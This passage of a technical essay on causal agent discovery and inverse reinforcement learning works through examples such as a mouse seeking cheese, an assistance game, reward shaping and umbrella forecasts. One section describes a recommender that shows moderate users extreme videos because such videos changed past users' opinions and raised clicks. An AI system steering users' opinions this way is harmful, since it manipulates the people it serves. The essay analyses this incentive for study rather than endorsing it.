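Even with perfect data, the algorithm can return the wrong diagram. Kenton and colleagues give two examples, both of which break their assumption about how each agent's decisions and utilities are connected. In other cases the labels are right for the variables in the model, but would have been different if the modeller had chosen different variables.

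### Two agents with one goal

In an assistance game, a robot helps a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. The person knows their own preferences, θ, and makes two decisions. The robot also makes two decisions, and it sees what the person does but not θ. Both try to maximize the same utility, U. The algorithm returns a diagram with one agent, although the true diagram has two.

Changing how U works can change all four decision rules, so terminal edges run from Ũ to each of them. The algorithm therefore assigns all four decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues believe the edges between the mechanisms are correct, so only the grouping of decisions is wrong.

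The algorithm's experiments cannot reveal this error. Suppose the person and the robot are carrying a sofa, and each heads for the left or right door. They get 1 if both go left, 2 if both go right and 0 if they split up. Leave-one-out discovery holds every decision rule fixed except one. If the robot's rule is fixed at "left", the person should go left. A single agent that controlled both of them, but could change only the person's move, would also send the person left.

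If both rules can change, a single agent would choose right for both. Two agents can get stuck on the left, because whoever switches alone gets 0. Seeing both go left would therefore be evidence of two agents, but both going right could happen with one agent or two.

Kenton and colleagues suggest, as a direction for future work, that memory might help to distinguish agents. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done can plan its last decision without knowing what rule it followed earlier, so its decision rules depend on one another in only one direction. In the assistance game, the dependence can go both ways. The robot needs to know the person's rule to learn about θ from their actions, and the person needs to know how the robot will react. A loop between decision rules would therefore be evidence of separate agents, though this test would probably mistake one forgetful agent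 for two.

Merging agents can be correct. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* treats a group as one agent if a simpler model, with a single agent in place of the group, correctly predicts the results of experiments on the group. The actor-critic system meets this standard because the actor and critic together behave like one agent that maximises the reward. Kenton and colleagues had proposed the one-agent diagram without proving it valid.

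The same paper simulates five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country pollutes. It then changes the citizens' preferences and tests whether treating each country as one agent predicts the new pollution levels. When the median vote decided, the model's average error was 0.142, compared with 1.248 for a baseline that predicted no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the model did worse than the baseline, with an error of 5.077 against 4.645. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it shows that people don't need the same preferences to act like one agent. Having the same preferences doesn't guarantee it either, as the example of the pair with the sofa shows.

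### A goal that depends on someone else's choice

In the other example from Kenton and colleagues, an agent's utility depends on another agent's action, not its own. For instance, a homeowner decides each night whether to leave a fierce dog in the yard. A burglar, who cannot see into the yard, decides whether to break in. Breaking in is worth 3 to the burglar if the dog is indoors and −5 if it is outside. The homeowner loses 10 in a burglary, wherever the dog is.

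Where the dog sleeps is a decision, and the homeowner's loss is a utility. The algorithm labels the burglar's decision and utility correctly, but it labels both of the homeowner's as chance variables. Whenever it tests the homeowner's rule, it holds the burglar's rule fixed. Whether or not the dog sleeps outside, the homeowner loses 10 if the burglar always breaks in and nothing if the burglar never does. The homeowner therefore has no reason to change where the dog sleeps.

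When the burglar can adapt, there is a good reason. If the dog is outside on a fraction g of nights and the burglar knows this, breaking in is worth

3(1 − g) − 5g = 3 − 8g

This is negative if g is above 3/8, so a homeowner who is known to leave the dog out every other night is safe. The protection comes from the homeowner's rule rather than from the dog's location on any particular night.

By assumption, Kenton and colleagues exclude agents that use their own rules in this way. They leave open which agents learn to do so and how to extend the algorithm to cover them. One could let the burglar's rule vary during the test, but the same change would cause problems in other cases. In the actor-critic example, the experimenter had to hold the critic's scores fixed to see that the actor cared about nothing else.

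### Ties and conventions

The proof assumes that agents break ties in a fixed order, which real animals may not do. Suppose the mouse faces the cheese whenever its direction doesn't affect where it ends up. When the ice always carries it to the left square, the mouse still turns towards the cheese, so it fails the effect test and the algorithm labels its direction a chance variable. But unlike the scent follower, this mouse chooses the best direction in every regime where the direction matters.

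*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* uses a looser definition, under which an agent may pick any of the best rules in each regime. The cheese-facing mouse then counts as an agent. The paper calls an agent non-trivial if its behaviour also differs between at least two regimes, which excludes the clockwork mouse. However, the scent follower still qualifies if its utility is constant, because every rule is then a best rule and its behaviour changes between regimes. One therefore also has to restrict the allowed utilities.

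Games can also have several equilibria. Suppose two robots often meet in a corridor. They can both keep left or both keep right, and neither side is better. An experimenter repaints the walls and retrains both robots. If each convention is equally likely to emerge from training, the robots will switch sides half the time, even though the paint doesn't affect either robot's utility.

Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the model has exactly one solution under every intervention. In the corridor, an experimenter can get the same effect by fixing one robot's rule, because the other robot then has only one best response. If she cannot, she has to repeat the training many times with each colour and compare how often each convention emerges. Even a reliable difference would not prove that the robots care about the paint, since the colour might only affect which convention they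 find first.

### Correct labels and a wrong conclusion

For the recommender whose reward comes from predicted clicks, the labels can be correct and still lead to the wrong conclusion that it has no incentive to influence users' opinions.

Suppose the predictions come from past users' clicks. Moderate users who saw a series of extreme videos became more extreme and clicked on 6 videos in 10, while those who saw moderate videos clicked on 5 in 10. The recommender therefore shows moderate users extreme videos. If people had been harder to influence, moderate users might have clicked on only 2 extreme videos in 10. The predictions would then have been different, and the recommender would have shown moderate videos.

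So the recommender shows extreme videos because of how they change people, although its reward does not depend on whether they change this particular user. The recommended content is still a decision and the predicted number of clicks is still a utility. The mechanism for predicted clicks responds to how people's opinions change, but predicted clicks affect nothing else in the model, so this response cannot be due to their effects. The response therefore fails the effect test, and the algorithm correctly does not label predicted clicks a decision.

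Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues, who proposed the design, probably had another way of making the predictions in mind. For example, a company could ask moderate people to rate each video separately, before any video could change their opinions. The labelled diagram would be the same, but it would be much more plausible that the recommender has no incentive to change opinions.

Freezing the predictions would stop the recommender from adapting if people became harder to influence, but it would not make the first version safe. The recommender would keep showing extreme videos because the frozen predictions would still reflect how such videos changed past users.

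### Leaving out a variable

Labels can also change without any error. Kenton and colleagues give the example of the graph B → T → C, where B is a blueprint for a thermometer, T is the finished thermometer, and C is whether its reading is correct. The designer would draw a different blueprint if she learned that people were going to measure temperature on a different scale, or if the workshop interpreted blueprints differently.

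| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | blueprint | correct reading | thermometer |
| Thermometer, correct reading | thermometer | correct reading | none |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer | none |

The thermometer can be a chance variable, a decision or a utility. If the blueprint is in the model, the thermometer's mechanism T̃ is the way the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers. This does not change when the temperature scale changes. If the blueprint is missing, T̃ is the overall distribution of thermometers:

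Pr(t) = Σ Pr(t | b) Pr(b), summed over the blueprints b

A new scale changes which blueprints the designer draws, which changes Pr(b) and therefore T̃. The thermometer now responds to the scale for the sake of a correct reading, so the algorithm labels the thermometer a decision. This is reasonable, since the designer decided what kind of thermometer to make.

If the model leaves out the correct reading, it doesn't show why the designer wants this kind of thermometer, so the algorithm treats the thermometer as her goal. Similarly, if the model leaves out whether the mouse finds cheese, the mouse seems to want to be on the right-hand square. This predicts the mouse's behaviour well only while the cheese stays in the same place.

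MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result for their measure of goal-directedness. If a decision and an outcome are related only through intermediate variables, the decision looks at least as strongly directed at those variables as at the outcome. An agent working towards an outcome next week will therefore also look as if it is working towards the intermediate variables tomorrow.

Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that they care about and know how to measure and change. The variables should also be logically independent, so that the value of one never rules out a value of another. Independence can be hard to achieve with utilities. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* gives the example of one agent that wants as many bicycles as possible and another that wants as few as possible. If each has its own utility node, fixing one node fixes the other by definition,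 even though neither causes the other.

### Frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something is an agent always depends on choices the observer makes, which the paper calls a reference frame. It argues that each of four common conditions for agency requires such a choice.

| Condition | What the observer chooses | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
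| It is separate from its surroundings | where to draw the boundary | a person with a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person |
| It is the source of its own actions | which causal variables to use | a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it |
| It has a goal | which goals are meaningful | a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees |
| It adapts | which changes in behaviour count | a policy that responds to its input, but always in the same way |

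For the second condition, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' own statement that discovering an agent is relative to a choice of variables. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and say they have not proved it formally.

One reply is that labels can depend on a frame and still be objective once the frame is fixed. If a passenger walks forwards at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h, their speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Similarly, the people who model the thermometer disagree about its label, but they can agree that the workshop would make different thermometers if the temperature scale changed. The proof of the algorithm also shows that a given set of variables has only one correct diagram, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

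The comparison with speed is imperfect, because adding 100 converts one speed into the other, while no equally simple rule converts labels. Abel and colleagues go too far when they call the choice of frame arbitrary, because they show that several frames can be plausible, but not that all frames are equally good. They themselves suggest that future researchers could choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain behaviour. For example, the one-agent model of the five countries predicts the effects of a change in preferences well under median voting but badly when a random citizen decides.

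Dependence on the choice of variables also complicates Kenton's suggestion of merging variables, which he expected not to change whether the system contains any agents. The 2022 paper says only that merging may affect whether the algorithm finds agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* partly supports his expectation by proving that merging variables whose mechanisms never respond to anything cannot create a non-trivial agent, provided that the new variable's parents keep all their detail. But merging can hide an agent. For example, if the experimenter records only whether the mouse found cheese, the model has one variable and no decisions.

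Everitt's defence of the work as a way to clarify concepts is less helpful here, because frame-dependence affects the concepts too. Someone reasoning through an imaginary experiment still has to choose variables, and a poor choice can be just as misleading as in a real one.

### Mechanism or ordinary variable

The modeller also has to decide which variables are mechanisms. Everitt replied to Carey that repeated games provide a natural division, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a later paper he wrote with MacDermott and others, says that the question of what makes something a mechanism "is left undefined". The paper's example is a mouse that can tell which side the cheese is on and runs towards it. A modeller can draw the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as a mechanism that its behaviour adapts to. The algorithm finds an agent only in the second drawing,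 even though both describe essentially the same system.

We can settle some cases by checking how often a quantity changes between runs. If the cheese moves before every run, its location is an ordinary variable, and if it stays in one place for many runs, its usual location is a mechanism. But drawing the location as an ordinary variable only leaves out the experiments that could show that the mouse is an agent, so it doesn't show that the mouse isn't one. The experimenter could still put the cheese behind glass, so that running towards it no longer works, and see whether the mouse stops.

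MacDermott and colleagues' own measure does not need mechanism variables, which makes it easier to apply. They say its main drawback is that a result from one set of conditions may not hold in others. Changing the mechanisms would be one way to test this, so leaving out mechanism variables loses some of the information they could provide.

Carey also objected that an action cannot retroactively affect the policy that produced it, so a policy can respond only to some internal representation of what its actions will do. He asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate its beliefs about the battle would have to be. Everitt gave the same answer as he had for the spinal reflex. Kenton and colleagues' definition depends only on whether the ant, or the process that produced it, would behave differently if fighting no longer helped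 the queen, so it doesn't require judging how accurate the ant's beliefs are.

### The lookup table

A definition that considers only behaviour may fail to distinguish the real mouse from a device that looks up the right answers. Suppose the clockwork mouse contains a card listing the best direction for each of the 16 combinations of ice and cheese that the algorithm uses. A sensor reads the current combination and the device follows the card. It passes the same tests as the real mouse and gets the same labels. In principle, somebody could write such a card for any finite list of regimes.

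The philosopher Ned Block described a similar device in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His machine stores a sensible reply for every point in every conversation up to a certain length. It could pass for an intelligent speaker, but Block argued that it would not be intelligent, because the only intelligence would be its programmers'. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

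The mouse with the card fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because within the 16 regimes it changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects. The algorithm has therefore applied the definition correctly, though someone who thinks that an agent must also work out what to do has a reason to reject the definition.

Abel and colleagues point out that one can describe any policy, including the real mouse's, as a fixed rule that takes the regime as an input. Describing the device this way because its card never changes therefore doesn't distinguish it from the mouse.

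A better way to distinguish the device from the mouse is to try a regime that is not on the card. If the experimenter adds a fourth square or makes the cheese taste awful, the mouse may adapt, but the card has no entry for either change. The person who wrote the card could write a new one, so the device and its author together adapt to more changes than the device does alone. Anyone who claims that something adapts should therefore specify the system, the changes it adapts to, and how much time it has to adapt.

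Cards also become impractical in larger systems. Suppose the consequences of a choice depend on ten binary variables with two binary parents each. Every variable has 16 possible deterministic mechanisms, which gives 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, regimes. If a card covers a tenth of them and the device guesses between two options in the rest, the device will be right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of randomly chosen regimes (ignoring ties). Its chance of being right in 20 out of 20 is 0.55²⁰, or about 1 in 156,000. The experimenter can therefore rule out such a card without testing every regime, as long as she chooses the test regimes at random after the card is finished.

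A device that passed this test might still use a rule much shorter than a card. The clockwork mouse could handle every value of p and q with only a chip that calculates the sign of (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The mouse would then do as well as the real one with any ice and any placement of the cheese, but it would still go after cheese that tasted awful.

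## Recovering the utility function

Once the investigator knows that the mouse wants cheese for its own sake, she can ask how much the mouse values it. There is nothing more to find out about the original mouse, because with only two outcomes, its best direction depends only on which one it prefers. But suppose the squares can also hold bread. A mouse that prefers cheese to bread and bread to nothing might value cheese, bread and nothing at 1, 0.9 and 0, or at 1, 0.1 and 0. Given a choice between certain bread and a 50% chance of cheese, it would take the bread if it had the first set of values and gamble if it had the second.

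Most research on this question is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function gives the utility of each step, and the aim is to find a policy that gets as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the policy. It assumes that the investigator knows who is deciding and what the options are.

### Changes that never affect behaviour

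Replacing a utility function U with αU + c, where α > 0, is called a positive affine change, and it doesn't alter any choice between gambles. The values 1, 0.9 and 0 therefore represent the same preferences for the mouse as 25, 23 and 5. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They remove it by setting the utility of the worst state to 0 and that of the best to 1.

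A constant utility makes every rule optimal, so Amin and Singh conclude that no experiment can exclude it. Kenton and colleagues' assumption about ties would exclude it, since an indifferent mouse would then never switch rules.

When an agent makes a series of choices, a further ambiguity appears. Such agents usually have a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number. Potential shaping replaces the reward R with

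R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′.

For example, suppose a mouse lives in a nest next to a larder, and at each step it either stays where it is or walks to the other place. Let γ be 0.5. Under R, the mouse gets 1 for every step that it starts in the larder. Let Φ be 2 for the larder and 0 for the nest.

| Move | R | Calculation | R′ |
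| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays in the nest | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Nest to larder | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Stays in the larder | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 | 0 |
| Larder to nest | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 | −1 |

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Shaping adds a term to the reward for each move, calculated from the values of a function Φ at the states before and after it. Suppose a mouse with reward R likes being in the larder, while a mouse with the shaped reward R′ likes going in, dislikes going out, and gets nothing from being there. Both do best by going to the larder and staying. Over any series of moves, the added terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only −Φ(starting state), which the mouse cannot change.

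### What one environment reveals

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They assumed a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the state. As Amin and Singh present the result, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

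Here P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under π, and P_a contains the same probabilities if the agent takes action a in every state. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the long-run value of each state under π. The inequality means the agent could never gain by taking a once and then going back to π. For the mouse that goes to the larder and stays, it reduces to R(larder) ≥ R(nest), which allows the larder to be worth a thousand times as much as the nest or exactly the same.

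Among the compatible rewards, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relays the criticism that such methods require the observed behaviour to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. A mouse that slightly prefers the larder goes there just as reliably as one that strongly prefers it, so the method, rather than the mouse's preference, determines the width of the margin.

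If an agent makes small mistakes more often than large ones, its error rate shows how strongly it prefers one option to another, as well as which one it prefers. In a common model, the agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads them over the options. If it picks bread over nothing 88% of the time in a one-off choice, it values bread more by λ log(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2λ. The investigator needs to know λ to calculate this difference.

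This is still not enough for a series of choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an investigator who knows λ, the discount factor, the agent's exact policy and the probability T(s′ | s, a) of every move. They prove that for any function v of the state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces the observed policy, with v(s) as the long-run value of state s. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and n unknowns remain. For the nest and the larder, the policy supplies two numbers and the reward function has four.

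*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) allows rewards to depend on where an action leads. Noisy choices then leave the reward function ambiguous in two ways. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, if one lottery ticket in ten wins, an agent that gets 1 for every ticket behaves like an agent that gets 10 for every winning ticket. An exactly optimal policy leaves these ambiguities and many more.

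Recent work confirms this limit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for noisy choices to continuous states and actions. When the starting distribution and transition probabilities are fixed, one can identify the reward only up to potential shaping and changes on events of probability zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and describes two conventions for selecting a single reward, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. The selected reward is only as trustworthy as the convention used to select it.

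### Several environments

Suppose the experimenter installs a moving belt in the nest. If the mouse sits still, the belt carries it into the larder, and if it walks towards the larder, it stays in the nest. Suppose also that the R′ mouse gets its reward of 1 for walking towards the larder, wherever it ends up. The table shows what each action in the nest is worth if the mouse acts optimally afterwards.

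| Action in the nest | R (likes the larder) | R′ (likes walking towards it) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No belt, walks | 1 | 1 |
| No belt, sits still | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Belt, walks | 0.5 | 2 |
| Belt, sits still | 1 | 0 |

The two columns differ only when the belt is present, in which case the mouse that likes the larder sits still and the other walks on the spot indefinitely.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, if the agent has the same reward in both and the environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "enough" into a condition that one can check. For each action a, write the two blocks

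I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ

side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the transition probabilities in the two environments, then stack the results for all actions. The reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the nest with and without the belt, the rank is 3, which is what two states require.

Changing the discount factor γ can also distinguish R from R′. An experimenter can change it by altering the chance that a run ends after each step, because rewards that may never arrive count for less. Suppose she removes the belt and raises γ from 0.5 to 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the value of walking to the larder was 0.5 higher than that of sitting still under both rewards. At γ = 0.9, it is 0.9 higher under R and 0.1 higher under R′. A mouse that always chooses the best action would still walk under either reward. But if mice choose each action with a probability proportional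 to the exponential of four times its value, they walk 88% of the time under both rewards at γ = 0.5, and 97% of the time under R and 60% under R′ at γ = 0.9.

The belt experiment assumes that R′ rewards the attempt to reach the larder. If R′ instead rewards getting there, both mice sit still on the belt, and they will behave the same in every other environment with γ = 0.5. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on where actions lead, an investigator who has learned the reward in one environment may know nothing about the expected reward of any action whose transition probabilities are different in the next.

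Some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is never fully identifiable if the state includes something that evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else, such as the weather. For instance, a liking for sunshine doesn't affect the choices of a mouse that cannot change the weather, though it would if the mouse could control a sunlamp.

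Predicting an agent's behavior in a new environment does not always require knowing its exact reward. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a windy grid, where full identification is impossible. Every reward compatible with the agents' behavior under four different wind distributions led to optimal policies under new ones. In a model of a firm's investment, where productivity changes independently of what the firm does, their matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment made the weights exactly identifiable.

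For games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly seeks only a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses as the true one. It assumes that players are approximately optimal, and finds that observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough even to find such a reward. For example, if a firm hires everybody, workers have no reason to get a degree, so their choices cannot show how much they would sacrifice for a job.

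### Choosing the experiments

Amin and Singh ask how many environments an experimenter needs if she can design them freely. They give a three-step procedure, assuming an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state.

1. Arrange the states in pairs and let the agent choose which state of each pair to stay in. Repeat with the winners until one state, the best, is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
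2. For every other state s, let the agent either stay in s forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best, again forever.
3. If the agent gambles, raise α, and if it stays, lower α, halving the remaining range each time.

When the agent is indifferent, R(s) = αR_min + (1 − α)R_max. If the mouse stops gambling on cheese once α passes 0.4, bread is worth 0.6 on a scale where nothing is 0 and cheese is 1. Halving the range of possible values seven times is enough to find this number to within 0.01. Since one environment can test all the states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The agent must know the odds, because a wrong belief about them can lead to the same choices as a different utility.

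Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. This experimenter can compare rewards using distances instead of gambles. If the agent goes to a reward 4 steps away and stays there, rather than going to one 11 steps away, then with a discount factor of 0.8 the nearer reward must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) times as much as the farther one. Amin and Singh's algorithm picks each new maze to guarantee the largest possible reduction in the set of rewards compatible with the agent's behavior. They tested it on simulated agents in a 10 × 10 maze, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth 0. The best method that used a single maze still had a maximum error of more than 5.

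### A utility for a clockwork toy

The methods of Ng and Russell, Amin and Singh, Cao and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues, and Rolland and colleagues all take the decision-maker as given, so they can infer a utility function even when the system contains no decision-maker.

Suppose a toy chooses at random. In the nest, it walks towards the larder 88% of the time, and in the larder, it stays put 88% of the time, whether or not there is a belt. Setting v to 0 in Cao and colleagues' formula gives

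f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s)

This reward fits the toy's behaviour in both environments and makes walking in the nest worth about 2λ more than sitting still there. Since the two environments pass Rolland and colleagues' test, the only other rewards that fit are those that differ from this one by a constant. The investigator would conclude that the toy enjoys walking in the nest and sitting still in the larder.

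Adding more environments would not expose the mistake, because the same reward fits a fixed policy in all of them. The investigator could expose it by allowing the reward to depend only on where the toy is. No reward would then fit both environments, and she would learn that one of her assumptions is wrong. But a unique utility on its own is not evidence that the toy is making a decision. She has to establish this separately, by checking whether the toy adapts to bring about some outcome other than its own movements.

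### When the planner is unknown

All of these methods also assume a known link between what an agent wants and what it does, such as exact or noisy optimality. Armstrong and Mindermann divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, and do not assume this link is known. The original mouse wants cheese and is good at getting it. A mouse that hates cheese but is perfectly bad at avoiding it would behave identically in all 16 regimes of ice and cheese, so the experiments that detect the clockwork mouse cannot tell these two apart.

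Simplicity does not separate them either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and adding two minus signs turns either mouse into the other, so their programs are almost equally long. Simplicity even favours contrived pairs, such as one with a reward for doing whatever one does. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces, and the contrived pairs are only slightly more complex than that policy. A pair that matches our judgements about a person is longer because it must also describe that person's biases and how large their effects are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine.

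The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the reasonable pair is longer than the contrived ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. If human brains contain something like goals and a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may already include both, and the reasonable pair would then be about as short as the contrived ones. Even so, it would only tie with other pairs, including the one with both signs reversed.

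More data would not distinguish between the two pairs, because they are what *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, calls "prediction-identical". This does not matter to someone who only wants to predict the mouse, but someone who wants to help it should give it more cheese under one theory and none under the other.

One reply is to assume more about the planner. We can rule out the cheese-hating mouse if we assume that mice do better than chance at getting what they want, which is hard to doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann welcome such assumptions, which they call normative, but claim that observation alone cannot supply them.

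A weak assumption like this one leaves many utility functions possible, but a stronger one may be false. Noisy rationality allows for random slips but not for systematic mistakes. If someone plans every night to go to bed early but always stays up, a method based on noisy rationality will infer that they prefer to stay up. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. This helps if the model includes the person's bias, but people have many biases.

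Another approach is to ask people to compare short pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people's errors become more likely in a specific way as the options get closer in value, enough answers will determine the exact reward for every possible step. Potential shaping is no longer a problem, because one can ask directly whether going into the larder is better than staying in it. Error-free answers would reveal less, because they would only rank the options.

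But answering questions is also behaviour, and if someone always named the worse option, the investigator would infer the reversed reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to fit the assumed model perfectly, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects what people say they value. Using comparisons therefore replaces an assumption about how well people plan with one about how well they report their preferences. The second assumption seems considerably safer when the choice is between two short, concrete experiences.

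## Inferring information edges and move order

People's actions depend on what they know as well as what they want. Someone who goes out without an umbrella and gets soaked may not mind the rain, or may not have seen the forecast. The investigator therefore also has to find the information edges to complete the influence diagram. With several agents, these edges also determine who can react to whom.

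### Available information and used information

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecast is right 80% of the time whatever the weather. Getting wet costs 1. An umbrella keeps its owner dry, but carrying it costs c, because umbrellas are a nuisance. The forecast predicts rain on 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of days, so

Pr(rain | forecast of rain) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Pr(rain | forecast of dry weather) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.10

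Carrying the umbrella is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is greater than c.

| Cost of carrying | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather | No forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | carry | carry | carry |
| 0.3 | carry | leave at home | either |
| 0.7 | leave at home | leave at home | leave at home |

At a cost of 0.05, the owner can see the forecast but carries the umbrella every day regardless, as someone who had never seen a forecast would. At 0.3, the owner carries it only when the forecast is for rain. Someone who could not see the forecast would be indifferent at this cost, and could match the forecast only by luck.

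The information edge therefore shows up in behaviour only if c is between about 0.10 and 0.63. An experimenter can get into this range by handing out heavier umbrellas, or she can improve the forecast. Once the forecast is right more than about 89% of the time, the chance of rain after a dry forecast is below 5%, and the owner will leave even a light umbrella at home. Both changes are mechanism interventions, so they work only if the owner knows about them.

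Some information is useless to a decision-maker whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. Hammond and colleagues point out that one can often delete edges that carry such "ignorable information" before solving a game. For example, the newspaper may print yesterday's lottery numbers next to the forecast. Changing the umbrella's weight or the forecast's accuracy would not reveal whether the umbrella's owner reads the lottery numbers.

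### Hidden signals

A person may carry an umbrella on exactly the days when rain is forecast without ever having seen the forecast. Suppose the forecaster predicts rain exactly when the air pressure is low, and the person decides by checking a barometer at home. If the barometer readings are missing from the data, the person seems to be following the forecast.

The experimenter can test this by secretly replacing the forecast with a forecast of rain on a few days chosen at random. Someone who relies on the forecast will carry the umbrella on all of these days, while someone who relies on the barometer will carry it on 38% of them, as usual.

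This is an object-level intervention. Such interventions cannot show whether the umbrella is a decision, but they are the right tool for finding out what the rule responds to. A mechanism intervention could hide the edge. If the experimenter announced that a coin toss would determine every future forecast, a sensible owner would ignore the forecasts, and the test would wrongly suggest that the owner had never seen them.

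She can reveal part of the experiment. Suppose she announces that half of the forecasts, chosen at random, will be coin tosses. A forecast of rain then means a 44% chance of rain, and a dry forecast means a 19% chance. At a cost of 0.3, following the forecast is still best, so she can compare what people do after tosses that come up "rain" with what they do after tosses that come up "dry".

### Edges that nobody uses

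At a cost of 0.05, the owner carries the umbrella whatever the forecast, so falsifying the forecast doesn't change what the owner does. Kenton and colleagues can recover such unused edges only because they let the experimenter impose a rule that uses everything the agent observes. Here, the experimenter would make the owner carry the umbrella exactly when rain is forecast. Changing the forecast would then change what the owner does, so the algorithm would draw the edge.

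The difficulty is knowing which rules she can impose. An owner who cannot see the forecast cannot follow it, so listing the rules available to the owner requires already knowing whether the owner sees the forecast. If the owner is a program, she can look up which inputs are connected. She could offer a human owner a large bonus for matching the forecast. Someone who knows the forecast can match it every day, but someone with no information about it can match it on at most 62% of days, by always leaving the umbrella at home.

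A bonus may also persuade people to look up a forecast that they would normally ignore. The experiment then measures what they can find out, which may be more than they usually know. To avoid this, the experimenter could offer the bonus at the front door, when it is too late to check the forecast. People could still infer the forecast from a barometer, so she should also falsify some of the forecasts.

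Another option is to hide information. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, consider removing the edge from university to the job offer in the job market, for example by deleting degrees from application forms. This also changes the links between decision rules. Before the change, the firm's best hiring rule depended on which workers went to university, because that determined what the firm could infer about temperament from a degree. Afterwards, it depends only on how many workers are hard-working.

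Mishra and colleagues also show that sending every worker to university has the same side effect. The firm can still see degrees, but every worker has one, so the workers' own rule no longer matters to the firm. If half the workers are hard-working, the firm's best response in both cases is to hire everyone. A missing link between two decision rules therefore does not prove that an information edge is missing.

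### Move order as information

As with sealed bids submitted on different days, the order of moves matters for strategy only through what each agent knows.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Firm 2 has a cost of 20 per unit. If firm 1 produces q₁, firm 2's profit is (100 − q₁ − q₂ − 20)q₂, which is greatest when

q₂ = (80 − q₁) / 2

In the sequential game, firm 2 sees q₁ before it chooses. This is a Stackelberg game, with firm 1 as the leader and firm 2 as the follower. The leader knows that each extra unit it makes will cause the follower to make half a unit less. Given the follower's response, the price is 60 − q₁/2. If the leader also has a unit cost of 20, its profit is (40 − q₁/2)q₁, which is greatest at q₁ = 40. The follower then produces 20.

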